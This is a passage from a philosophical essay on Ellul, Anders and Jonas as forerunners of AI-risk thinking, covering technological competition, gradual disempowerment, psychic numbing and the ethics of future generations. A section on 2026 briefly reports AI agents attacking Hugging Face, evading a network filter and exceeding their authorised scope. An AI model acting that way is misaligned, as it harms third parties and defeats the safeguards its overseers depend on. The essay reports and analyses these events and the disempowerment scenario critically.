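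The first half of this passage applies Ellul's idea of automatic choice to decision-making itself. Kurzweil's readers did not learn who wrote the passage until they turned the page.

Bill Joy, a founder of Sun Microsystems, read part of the book before publication, after a chance meeting with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in 1998. Joy (2000) recounts in *Why the future doesn't need us* that the passage troubled him more than anything else in the book. One of Kaczynski's bombs had gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy called the attacks murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning. He began showing the passage to friends and watching how they reacted when they learned who wrote it.

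Joy then made a different argument, about the technologies he feared most, those that can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but an engineered germ, a robot or a microscopic machine could multiply, and a small group might build one with knowledge alone. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research and letting inspectors verify it, and he cited the 1972 treaty against biological weapons as a precedent. He also worried that momentum could keep research going after the original reason for it had gone, as when the Manhattan Project physicists, who had started work for fear of a German bomb, carried on after Germany's defeat.

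Joy never mentions Ellul. His claim that small, individually sensible advances add up to great danger resembles Ellul's thinking, but Joy had spent 25 years in computing and may have reached the idea by himself.

Early papers on existential risk cited Joy, and Dupuy read him too. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom also considered whether people can give up a dangerous technology. He thought it was probably impossible to stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and he advised speeding up protective technologies and slowing down harmful ones. His view of commercial technology is close to Ellul's, but he based it on competition between states and the difficulty of surveillance, without relying on Ellul.

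Ellul's influence on Kaczynski is well documented, as is the effect of Kaczynski's passage on Joy, but the only evidence of influence after Joy is that later writers cite him. Much of Ellul's argument was lost along the way. He wrote about methods of every kind, so his argument could apply to a tax office, and he gave much of his attention to methods that work on people, such as propaganda. *Technique and Control* (Elwell, 2026), a study of his sociology, devotes three of its nine chapters to propaganda. Kaczynski's passage is about intelligent machines, and Joy's article puts more emphasis on laboratory accidents and terrorism than on the slow growth of dependence.

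Kaczynski, the first link between Ellul and writing on extinction, did not keep Ellul's rejection of violence. As the Cambridge scholar Sean Fleming summarises him in UnHerd, Kaczynski reasoned that since nobody can control the technological system, nobody can reform it, so revolutionaries must overthrow it. Ellul wrote a book against violence, arguing that it provokes more violence, that those who use it always find a justification, and that they cannot easily stop once they have begun. He understood why oppressed people turn to it but denied that a Christian could justify it. A bombing campaign is also a technique by his definition, since the bomber picks the method for its effect. Mosaic notes that Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, honoured Ellul for helping to save French Jews.

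### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent work to Ellul's argument. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI system ever seeks power and each one does what its owner asks.

In this account, economies and states serve people fairly well because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, who can refuse orders. In the United States, labour has received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI systems take over the work, that dependence ends. A company that insists on close human oversight will lose to one that does not, just as the weaver lost to his neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil states, which raise little tax from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If a government taxed AI to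 support displaced workers, they would have an income but would rely on a state that no longer needed them.

Kulveit and colleagues do not cite Ellul. Their references include Marshall McLuhan and the sociologist Anthony Giddens, but none of the philosophers of technology from Heidegger to Stiegler. Two of their sources come close to his ideas. One is a 2015 article on technological determinism by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who stresses that economic and military competition limit what societies can do even when each person is free to make an uncompetitive choice. In the other, MacInnes and colleagues (2024) argue that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people", which closely matches what Ellul called automatic choice. Scholars have discussed Ellul in the debate about determinism for decades, so some of his thinking may have reached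 AI research that way, but the reference list does not prove it.

Ellul also disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues, who think human participation has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests. In 1954, when people still did nearly all the work, he thought they had already lost control. He argued that propaganda, vocational guidance and amusement fit people to the system, so participating protects them very little. If he is right, requiring a human to approve every important decision will achieve almost nothing, because the official who signs will have learned to want what the procedure requires. The oil states are evidence against him. Governments do seem to treat citizens better when they need them, which suggests that participation has given people some protection.

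### The charge of determinism

Critics have long called Ellul a technological determinist who thinks society merely adapts to technical progress, and Crabtree (2022) notes that some readers still find him too deterministic. A related complaint is that talk of autonomous technique gives powerful people an excuse. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that even senior managers were presenting themselves as innocent victims of a technology for which they accepted no responsibility.

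Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, brings the same charge against *Gradual Disempowerment*, and most of it applies to Ellul as well. He objects that in such scenarios all feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People normally react to what they expect. If customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, and Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before any such system exists. He also borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

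Ellul answered the charge in his foreword to the revised American edition. He said he was describing what would probably happen if people did nothing, and that three things could change it: a war that destroyed most of technical civilization, an act of God, or a growing number of people who saw the danger and asserted their freedom. Elsewhere, in a passage Azaïs uses as an epigraph, he wrote that redirecting the system would take "a tremendous effort". *Technological Determinism*, a set of lecture notes, attributes to him the view that technology is taking on the character of an independent force because people have abdicated responsibility.

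Ellul even had an example of a society that refused, the Greeks. He believed that in the golden age of their science they could have put it to technical use but chose not to, because they distrusted power and valued self-control. The example is doubtful because, as he half admits, a society with slaves had less reason to save labour. Marx gives a better example in *Capital*. In 1685 an imperial edict banned the ribbon loom throughout Germany to protect weavers, and Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765. The weavers eventually lost, but the law had held the machine back for eighty years by binding their competitors too, which no single weaver could have done.

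### Pauses and releases in 2026

Several AI companies had to choose between speed and caution in 2026. These events can test Ellul's thesis only if some outcome would count against it. The fairest such outcome is that a company gives up a more capable system for moral or political reasons and sticks to that decision even though it is expensive.

Anthropic's conduct in February fits Ellul's account well. The company, known for its concern with safety, had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It then followed the weaver's reasoning and rewrote its policy so that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

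OpenAI's conduct is harder for him to explain. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September another agent got around a network filter, and OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. No law required OpenAI to pause training or shelve the release. Anthropic had released a new model on 22 September, and Google announced one on 30 September.

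Ellul could reply that a model that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and that OpenAI has promised to resume training once it has better safeguards, which are more technique. That is a reasonable account of the shelved release. But if both pauses and races count as evidence for his theory, nothing could refute it. The pauses refute the strong claim that nobody can stop, though they do not show that a company would hold back a system that worked as intended, and no company did so in these cases.

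The calls for a slower pace give Ellul's critics somewhat more support. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. People at the centre of the race had described the trap they were in and asked for a way out. Ellul hoped for this awareness, and Jedlička accuses theories of autonomous technique of ignoring it. However, Anthropic and OpenAI committed themselves only to the evaluators, who do not by themselves slow anyone down.

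The other two steps need competitors and governments, and their response was weak. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. The United States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November. Nothing yet binds the competitors as the edict of 1685 did, so each company that pauses still bears the loss alone.

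## Anders on the bomb, the electronic brain and human obsolescence

Anders thought people had begun to make things whose effects they could neither picture nor feel, and that this inability put the survival of humanity at risk. Competition does not explain this inability, though it does explain why Ellul's weaver, who understood the flying shuttle well enough, bought one because his neighbours had. *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) consists of four essays, on shame, on radio and television, on Samuel Beckett's play *Waiting for Godot* and on the atomic bomb.

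### Promethean shame

In March 1942 Anders, then in exile in California, toured a technical exhibition with a man he calls T. Whenever one of the complicated machines started to run, T. lowered his eyes and stopped talking. He also hid his hands behind his back, as if such clumsy instruments did not belong there. The first essay in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (Anders, 1956) opens with Anders's diary of that week, in which he named T.'s feeling Promethean shame, after Prometheus, the Titan of Greek myth who stole fire from the gods for humankind.

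Anders thought T. was ashamed of having been born. Engineers had calculated every part of the machines in front of him, while he had come into the world through procreation, which was old and haphazard. The self-made man of the nineteenth century had wanted to owe his existence to no one but himself. T. would also have liked to be a product, but only because he now saw anything that had not been made as inferior.

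Anders read these entries to other people and answers three of their objections. One was that people built the machines and so should be proud of them. He replies that about 99 per cent of people had no part in building them. Each factory worker performs such a small step that they cannot recognise their own work in the result, and everyone else encounters the machines as goods for sale, most of which they can't afford. Another objection was that this was only reification, the Marxist term for turning people into things. He answers that T. suffered from not being enough of a thing.

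The remaining objection was that nobody had ever seen this shame. Anders replies that shame hides itself, and that an ashamed person may act boldly, like someone who wears a torn dress as though it had no tear. That is true of shame, but it also protects the theory from evidence, because a man who hides his hands and a man who waves them about can both be counted as ashamed. T. said nothing during the tour, so even the original case depends on how Anders interpreted his behaviour.

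### Human engineering

An American air force instructor told his cadets, perhaps as a joke, that the human being was a "faulty construction" for the tasks ahead. Anders points out that only someone who already judges people by the standards of machines could say this. But the instructor had a reason, because engineers keep redesigning aircraft while the pilot's body hardly differs from a cave dweller's. If Icarus fell today, Anders remarks, the fault would lie with Icarus and not with his wings. This reverses the view people like to hold, that machines are rigid and humans are adaptable.

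Anders used the American term "human engineering" for experiments that fit the body to the equipment, so that a pilot who cannot become a machine can at least try to resemble one. Engineers put a man in a cold chamber, a low-pressure chamber or a centrifuge to find the most he can bear. He trains until he can bear it fairly easily, and then they raise the level. Anders compares these trials to the rites in which boys suffer to join the adults, except that the machines now count as the adults.

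Human engineering also puts the machine's requirements before the person's needs. Advertisers may create a customer's needs, but those needs are still the customer's, whereas the pilot in the centrifuge has to supply what the aircraft lacks. Anders thought people had begun to believe they ought to let a device do whatever it could do. He believed this partly explained the anger at opponents of the hydrogen bomb, whose critics treated them as if they were holding back a gifted child.

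A simpler explanation of the centrifuge is that pilots who have trained in one are less likely to faint and crash. A pilot can want this safety without feeling inferior to his aircraft. Anders accurately describes how a machine's requirements can set the standard for a person, but he doesn't show that shame is the motive.

### The Promethean gap

T. felt that he had fallen behind his own products, and Anders calls this distance between people and their products the Promethean gap. People can make a hydrogen bomb but cannot picture what it would do. They can kill hundreds of thousands from the air but cannot mourn them or feel remorse. The gap also separates knowledge from conscience, and the machine from the human body. Marx had noticed that ideas lag behind economic conditions, and Anders regarded this as one example of a much wider pattern.

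Anders's explanation is that some human abilities stretch further than others. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, quotes him as saying that each faculty has its own "holding capacity" and its own elasticity. A man who kills one person may feel remorse for years, but if he kills a hundred thousand, he cannot feel a hundred thousand times as much. The bomb's destructive power has no such limit. In one of his English essays, quoted by The Brooklyn Rail, Anders called people of the atomic age "inverted Utopians" because they could not imagine what they were building, whereas ordinary utopians cannot build the world they imagine.

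Anders wanted philosophers to study the limits of imagination, feeling and responsibility as carefully as they had studied the limits of reason. He also defended exaggeration as a method. He argued that some things are invisible to the naked eye, so a writer who wants to show them has to enlarge them, as a microscope does. The comparison is only partly fair, because a microscope enlarges everything in view by the same amount, while a writer chooses what to enlarge.

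### Apocalypse blindness

In Dissent (1956), Anders proposed replacing the sentence "All men are mortal" with the statement that mankind as a whole can be exterminated. Everyone in 1956 had heard of this possibility, yet most people went on as before, a condition he called apocalypse blindness. *Unworldliness* (Bolin, 2024) retells a fable from Anders's book in which a gnome "cures" a blind man by making him blind to his blindness too.

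Anders thought people failed to fear the bomb mainly because of the Promethean gap. He called the bomb supraliminal, meaning too large to notice, by analogy with subliminal stimuli, which are too small to notice. He also gave historical causes. Europeans had believed for two centuries that the world was bound to improve, so they saw anything bad as merely not improved yet and could not imagine history ending. Earlier Christians who expected the Last Judgment had been able to fear such an end.

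The division of labour had a similar effect on conscience. A worker in an arms factory is responsible for doing his own step properly, and nobody asks him what he thinks of the finished product. A conscientious worker may therefore help to make something monstrous and feel satisfied with his work. Anders called the workplace "the birthplace of the conformist", and he explained in the same way why so many ordinary people took part in Nazi crimes. Specialisation also let people assume that the survival of humanity was another department's responsibility. Anders took governments' referral of the question to expert committees as proof of moral blindness.

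The evidence from Anders's own time is mixed. *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True* (Costello, 2014) cites opinion polls from the late 1950s in which most West Germans rejected nuclear weapons for their country. Some told the researchers that atomic rearmament meant war and annihilation, so they were not blind to the danger in any ordinary sense. But their fear faded while the weapons remained, and Anders's theory explains that change better than it explains why they were afraid in the first place.

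### The electric brain

Anders tells a story about General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the American-led forces in the Korean War. MacArthur had proposed measures that could have started a third world war, and his superiors took the decision away from him. They gave it to an "electric brain" instead of making it themselves or entrusting it to someone with better political or moral judgment. They fed the machine figures about the economies of both sides and accepted the result. Anders jokes bitterly that they wanted an objective judgment and thought only an object could deliver one.

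Anders concluded that somebody has to turn the question into data before the machine starts, so grief and the destruction of a city count only if they can be expressed as numbers. By the time the answer comes out, the moral question has disappeared without anyone answering it. Officials can also say that they did not make the decision. Political Theology Network's *Technological Totalitarianism* quotes his description of machines that "whirr and hum and assume responsibility" while people stand by and wash their hands.

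The story is almost certainly false. MacArthur wanted to bomb bases in Manchuria and blockade the Chinese coast, and he publicly attacked the government's refusal. President Truman dismissed him on 11 April 1951 after consulting his secretaries of state and defence and the military chiefs. In long Senate hearings afterwards, officials explained that they feared a war with the Soviet Union and would not let a general defy the president. In the standard accounts, no computer played a part. The first UNIVAC, the earliest American computer on commercial sale, had passed its acceptance tests less than two weeks before the dismissal. The air force was already experimenting with computers for planning supplies, and newspapers called all such machines electronic brains, so Anders may have exaggerated a report of something more modest. Political Theology Network's *On the Soul and Its Discontents*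 nevertheless retells the story as fact.

Without the general, the argument is a warning about a possible practice and no longer a report of an actual one. It still differs from the alignment argument. The wider war never came, so the machine in the story must have advised against it. An alignment researcher would find nothing wrong with such a machine, which served its users' purpose and gave a cautious answer, but Anders thought the officials had disgraced themselves merely by asking it.

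### Training the imagination

Anders wanted people both to produce less and to imagine more, because he thought their imagination had fallen behind what they produced. In his "Commandments in the Atomic Age" (1957), he told readers that their first thought on waking should be "Atom". He wanted them to then "violently widen" their imagination and feelings until they could grasp what they were doing and decide whether to accept it. He also urged them to have the courage to be afraid and to frighten their neighbours.

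Anders argued, according to Political Theology Network, that people needed new spiritual exercises, like those Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, had devised for his own time. Ignatius gave detailed instructions about what to picture and for how long, but Anders did not. According to a review in Public Discourse, Anders held that nobody could describe the right result in advance and that the attempt was what counted, so a reader cannot tell whether the exercises have worked. The reviewer's remedy is a Christian account of human nature, by which people could judge whether an invention does them good.

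Anders was more definite about what people should refuse to do. He rewrote Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. In his version, people should own and use only things whose built-in principles they could adopt as their own. Nobody could want to live by the principle of a hydrogen bomb, so nobody should have one. He also called for a "product strike", in which workers would refuse to make such weapons.

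Anders spent much of his later life on anti-nuclear organising. Costello describes how Anders recruited well-known scientists as correspondents and tried to persuade the public that people without scientific training were competent to judge the bomb. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, he came to endorse violence as emergency self-defence, which Ellul had ruled out. Costello concludes that Anders's methods could not keep up with the movement as it repeatedly split into new groups.

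### The Hiroshima pilot

Major Claude Eatherly flew the weather plane over Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and reported that conditions were good enough to bomb. After the war he committed a series of petty crimes, attempted suicide and spent long periods in psychiatric hospitals. Anders read about him and wrote to him in June 1959. Their letters appeared in 1961 as *Burning Conscience*, with a preface by Bertrand Russell.

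Anders thought Eatherly had become guilty without being wicked. Eatherly had done one small technical job in an enormous operation, and according to Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World*, it disturbed him no more at the time than any other flight. Afterwards he tried to feel what he had done and could not. Doctors regarded his distress as an illness, but Anders told him that it was a healthy response to an impossible task, and that anyone might find themselves in his position.

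Before he found Eatherly, Anders had already described a different bomber pilot in the introduction to his 1956 book. This pilot had tried after the war to take in what he had done and had fled to a monastery. After he had spent a year there, American papers quoted him as saying, "I still don't get it." Costello argues that Anders presented Eatherly as a moral example and as a symbol around which activists could unite. The real Eatherly did not fit this role so neatly. The journalist William Bradford Huie reported in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964) that Eatherly had left the air force after cheating in an examination. Huie found little sign of remorse about Hiroshima before the newspapers took up the case in the 1950s. Eatherly's defenders disputed this.

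Paul Tibbets, who flew the plane that dropped the bomb, said for the rest of his life that he slept well. Anders's theory can explain both Claude Eatherly, as a man struggling to close the gap, and Tibbets, as a man who never noticed it, so neither is good evidence for the theory.

### Numbness to large numbers

Psychologists have tested part of Anders's claim, mostly without referring to him. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton used the phrase "psychic numbing" in his work on survivors of Hiroshima. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people judge risks, used it to describe how people's feelings fail to grow with the number of victims.

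In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, people valued each life saved less when a disease threatened more people. They were asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant of ten million dollars. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000.

Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave students at an American university five dollars for an unrelated task, and then a chance to donate some of it to a charity. In an experiment with about 160 students, those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. The researchers had also tried telling students that people care more about individuals than about statistics. This reduced gifts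 to Rokia and hardly changed gifts to the millions. The result is discouraging for Anders's remedy, because thinking about the gap seemed to weaken students' feeling for Rokia without strengthening their feeling for the millions.

A newer replication did not find the main effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated these experiments online with about a thousand people, who said they would give about the same amount to one named child as to the statistical victims in an imaginary case. The use of imaginary money may explain some of the difference, but the team also reanalysed earlier research and found signs that journals had favoured positive results. They suggested that people are insensitive to numbers. That conclusion fits Anders's argument almost as well, because it also means that people's response does not grow with the number of victims. However, it does not support the idea that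 people feel properly for one victim and then freeze when there are more.

A survey experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) comes closer to his subject. They asked Americans about an imaginary war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save 20,000 American soldiers. Nearly 60 per cent approved of a strike that would kill two million Iranian civilians. Approval was about the same when the expected death toll was 100,000.

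These studies support the claim that feeling and judgment lag far behind the size of an event. They don't show that technology causes the lag, which appears for hunger and disease as well as for bombs. People have probably always been like this, but one decision can now kill far more of them. Anders could accept this, since he thought that human faculties had stayed the same while production grew. Another possible explanation for the Iranian result is that many respondents cared much more about their own country's soldiers than about foreigners. Someone with that view can imagine two million deaths clearly and still approve.

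### Judgments about extinction

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) studied how 2,507 people in Britain and the United States judged human extinction. Using a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, they asked participants to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Someone who chooses the difference between the second and third finds extinction uniquely bad, since it prevents all future generations as well as killing the last fifth of the living.

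In the main British sample, only about 23 per cent chose the second difference. The figure rose to 44 per cent when the victims were zebras, and to 47 per cent when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing them. It reached 50 per cent when the researchers reminded participants that humanity would recover from the smaller disaster but never from the larger one, and 77 per cent when they added that the long future would be extremely good. The researchers concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and do not think much about what comes afterwards.

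Anders would have recognised the 23 per cent. He wrote that if mankind dies today, the past dies with it, because nobody will remember it, and the future dies too. Yet a one-sentence reminder doubled the figure, which suggests that imagination is less rigid than he feared. Many participants could grasp the thought but had not considered it, which is encouraging for his remedy. Half of the participants still disagreed after the reminder, and they may have understood it. Some philosophers hold that extinction is bad because of the people it kills, and that nobody wrongs people who will never exist. More imagination will not necessarily change that ethical position.

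Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues later asked 2,147 people in the United States and China a more practical question. Participants wanted governments to spend much more on preventing extinction. The median American put its probability this century at 5 per cent, but people thought that it would have to be about 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority. Arguments did little to change their minds. This work did not repeat the 2019 experiment, but it suggests that a reminder can change an answer to a thought experiment more easily than it changes people's priorities. Blindness is the wrong word for people who give extinction a probability and want more money spent on preventing it, even if they rank it as one danger among several.

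### Readers in the age of AI

The University of Minnesota Press published the first complete English translation of the 1956 volume, by Christopher John Müller, in December 2025, as Progressive Geographies' *Günther Anders, The Obsolescence of the Human* (2025) announced. The delay of almost seventy years may be one reason so few English readers cite Anders. Dupuy, who read him in other languages, had already built a theory on the difficulty of believing in a catastrophe.

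Many new readers have gone straight to the passage about a man who sees a computer at work for the first time. Anders wrote that "the machine half gives him the creeps and half puts him to shame". Desperado Philosophy's *Promethean Shame* (2026) reposts some paragraphs by the writer Nicholas Carr, who finds that the passage describes people's first encounters with generative AI. The resemblance is strong, and in one respect the passage fits current machines better than those of 1956. Computers then could outdo a person at arithmetic, which few people take personally, but a program that writes a better letter than its user outdoes the user at something many people regard as part of themselves. Carr offers only an impression, and it would take surveys to establish whether users actually feel ashamed.

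Before the translation, Schwarz (2019) had used Anders more carefully in *Günther Anders in Silicon Valley*. She writes that the industry habitually presents AI as either an "incredible miracle" or an "incredible horror", and either way as something nobody can control. She uses Anders to direct attention back to the people who produce it. She worries that the ability to take moral responsibility weakens without exercise, and she recommends training the imagination, as Anders proposed. On this reading, dramatic warnings about AI can contribute to the problem if they make its makers seem like spectators.

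An essay from the Political Theology Network extends the argument to systems that sort job applications or help to make life-and-death decisions. People who work with such systems take speed and scale as the standard, by which humans will always look deficient. The essay also argues that Anders was not a determinist, because he blamed people for going along with their machines and so must have thought they could refuse.

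Applying the Promethean gap to AI raises a difficulty that these writers do not address. The makers of the bomb worked in secret, and Anders could say that the public had not imagined the result. By contrast, AI companies often talk publicly about catastrophe. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies continued to build more capable systems. A lack of imagination cannot fully explain why they continued. Anders might answer that they know the danger without feeling it, which is his gap between knowledge and conscience. Ellul's explanation, that each company continues because it expects the others to, is simpler and easier to check.

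### Exaggeration, the bomb and uneven power

Anders admitted that he exaggerated, but he did not say by how much. He argues, for instance, that women who wear make-up and nail varnish are turning themselves into manufactured goods, and that they now feel naked without this finish. Public Discourse objects that a woman who wants to look attractive is not offering herself for sale. Anders uses the example as everyday proof that people want to be things. If it fails, most of the evidence comes from T. and the air force.

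Pollmann quotes a letter in which a friend told Anders that he had become a "particularist" with a "nuclear idée fixe" and was missing out on life. Anders thought that whether humanity would survive came before any question about how it should live. That is a fair defence of his focus on the bomb, but it does not justify generalizing from the bomb to other technologies. A hydrogen bomb's worst effect is obvious and takes minutes, and hardly anyone wants it to happen. Television and computers have many effects, some of them welcome, and people can notice these and change what they do. An argument that works for the bomb may therefore fail for a device whose users have time to learn from its effects.

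The most serious objection is that Anders's "we" ignores differences of class and power. He wrote that it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a working-class one, and he considered the difference between the two sides of the Cold War secondary. Dawsey, a historian who admires him, objects from the left that this removes capital, competition and class from his account and blames machines for what their owners do. The Brooklyn Rail points out that some people can destroy the world while most can do nothing about it.

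In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. A full nuclear war might have killed people of every class, but this test took place far from Washington and endangered islanders who had no say in it. A failure of imagination may help to explain why officials accepted the risk to people so far away. It does not explain why those officials had the power to decide, and training everyone's imagination would have left that power with them.

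## Jonas's ethics of responsibility for the future

Jonas built his ethics around people who are not yet born and who, unlike the Marshall Islanders after the test of 1954, cannot protest. He worried less than Anders about nuclear war, because he thought that plain fear would usually restrain governments, and more about a slow catastrophe that nobody would decide to cause, brought on by rising production, consumption and population.

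*The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984, is Jonas's attempt to justify its central rule. He had already stated the rule in *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973), a lecture to scholars of religion, but he told them that he got stuck when he tried to justify it.

### Why older ethics could ignore the distant future

Jonas starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at human cleverness. People plough the earth every year and net the creatures of the sea without exhausting either. Nature outside the city would last whatever people did to one another inside it. Moral rules therefore covered dealings between people alive at the same time, and nobody blamed a person for the remote results of a well-meant act. Acting well did not take expert knowledge either, and Kant thought ordinary intelligence was enough.

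In Jonas's view, modern technology has changed this because its effects spread across the planet, last for generations, and are often irreversible. They also accumulate. One household's coal fire makes no difference to the climate, but after a century of such fires people have to act in a climate their ancestors never knew, so past experience is a poor guide.

The knowledge people need to foresee such effects lags behind the knowledge they need to produce them. Jonas concluded that ignorance of the consequences is itself a reason for restraint. He doubted that elected governments would show this restraint, since they answer to the living and "the non-existent has no lobby."

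### The imperative

Jonas, like Anders, thought that Kant's rule of acting only on principles that could hold for everyone needed rewriting. He objected that it tests only whether a principle is consistent, and a generation can consistently want to live well even if no generation follows it. Kant's test also asks people to imagine that everyone acts as they do, whereas the acts of a modern society really do have a combined effect. *La sabiduría del temor* (Coronel Tarancón, 2023) describes how Jonas reversed Kant's principle "you can because you must" to "you must because you can". Jonas's reason was that power over the future creates a duty towards it.

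Jonas worded his new imperative in four ways:

- People should act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".
- They should not destroy the future possibility of such life.
- They should not compromise the conditions for humanity's indefinite survival on earth.
- They should include "the future wholeness of Man" in what they will when they choose.

Jonas treats the four versions of his imperative as equivalent, but the third mentions only survival, while the others also protect a certain kind of life. A worldwide tyranny that kept everybody alive would satisfy the third and violate the first. Jonas clearly wanted the broader protection, since the practices that worried him included giving schoolchildren drugs to make them learn and pacifying aggressive people with electrodes in the brain. He also doubted that people should abolish ageing, because a world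 without death would have to be one without births, and so without people who see everything for the first time.

Jonas addressed the imperative to public policy because private conduct rarely has effects on this scale. This makes it easier to follow in one respect, since individuals do not have to calculate how everyday choices such as commuting affect the fate of humanity. But it depends on governments that, by his own account, have little reason to obey it.

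### The heuristics of fear

A heuristic is a method of discovery, and Jonas uses fear to discover what people value. Few people could say what makes a human life worth preserving. But a reader of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, in which the state breeds people in bottles and keeps them content with a drug, may recoil and realise how much she values having parents or being free to be unhappy. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) notes that Jonas gave the novel as an example. Jonas wrote that people know what they don't want much sooner than what they want, and that moral philosophy should therefore consult fears before wishes.

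Jonas derives two duties from this. The first is to form an idea of technology's distant effects, with help from scientific forecasts. The second is to let oneself be moved by that idea. A person facing an attacker does not have to try to be afraid, but fear for people three hundred years from now takes deliberate practice because nobody living today will share their fate. Anders had asked for something similar, and both demands are difficult because feeling does not grow in proportion to the number of people at risk.

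Jonas also wants fear to guide decisions. When forecasts conflict, he wants people to give the bad one priority over the good, because the stakes are enormous and foresight is poor. This step needs more support than he gives it. A film about an asteroid can teach its audience what they would miss even if no asteroid is coming, and Jonas says that a merely possible scenario is enough for discovering a value. But a government deciding whether to ban something also needs to know how likely the harm is.

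Jonas also defends people whose warnings don't come true. They warn to prevent the disaster, so it would be unjust to mock them when it doesn't happen. This defense is fair to people whose warnings worked, but it gives the public no way to tell them from people who were simply wrong, a problem Dupuy later took up.

### The ban on total stakes

Every action is partly a gamble with other people's interests, since nobody controls all its effects. Jonas accepts small gambles, but he thinks no one may stake everything that others have. From this he derives his strictest rule, that people must never gamble with "the existence or the essence of man as a whole". An individual may perhaps choose to die, but humanity has no right to choose extinction, because future people cannot agree to their own non-existence and nobody can presume that they would.

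Jonas made an exception for a statesman who risks his nation's existence in a war, but only to avert a terrible future, not to win a splendid one, since people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil. He thought that most technological ventures fail this test because they aim to improve a life that is already bearable.

Jonas's exception concerns a nation, and he does not work out a case in which humanity as a whole is in danger whatever people do. He justifies the exception by necessity, and that reason is at least as strong when doing nothing could also end in extinction, although a strict reader could say that the exception doesn't extend that far.

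### The newborn child and the purposes of nature

Jonas models responsibility on a parent's care for a newborn child, who can do nothing in return and will die without help. He thinks that anyone who sees a newborn breathing knows that somebody ought to look after it. In his view, the fact that the child exists is therefore enough to establish a duty. He uses this example to answer philosophers who, following David Hume, hold that no fact about what exists can by itself establish what ought to be done.

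The example is persuasive about the child, but a critic can reply that the onlooker already believed that children should live. It also applies poorly to future people, who do not yet exist and so cannot appeal to anyone. Jonas knew this, and held that the basic duty is owed to the idea of humanity and not to future individuals. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) quotes him in *The Heuristics of Fear* as saying that people are responsible first for the possibility of there being responsibility in the world. Jonas reasoned that there must be human beings because only they can take responsibility.

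Jonas uses biology to support this. Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* sets out the first part of his argument. People have purposes that affect what they do, and they are wholly natural beings that evolved from simpler ones. Jonas infers that purpose must be a basic part of nature, and he finds it even in the simplest organism that keeps itself alive. He then claims that a world with purposes is infinitely better than one without them. Living things affirm existence over non-existence by struggling to survive, and human beings can take on the duty of protecting what other creatures affirm blindly.

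Both steps are open to doubt. Purposes could have appeared late in evolution without being basic to nature, just as water is wet although no single molecule is. The claim that purposes are good rests on what Jonas calls intuitive certainty. He concedes in an endnote that he is exploiting his readers' spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views, and he concedes elsewhere that accepting the claim may be an ultimate metaphysical choice.

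Jonas's best reply is that opponents who say no duty follows from facts usually make an assumption too, that nature is matter without value. They borrow this picture from physics, which leaves value out for reasons of method. The reply shows that the picture is optional, but not that Jonas's alternative is true. Coronel Tarancón thinks Jonas actually gets from facts to duties by returning to the idea of the sacred. In 1973 Jonas did wonder whether any ethics could cope without the sacred, but he decided that ethics had to rest on reason because nobody can choose to have faith. His imperative does not depend on his biological argument, so someone who cares about future generations for another reason can adopt it.

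### Purpose in machines

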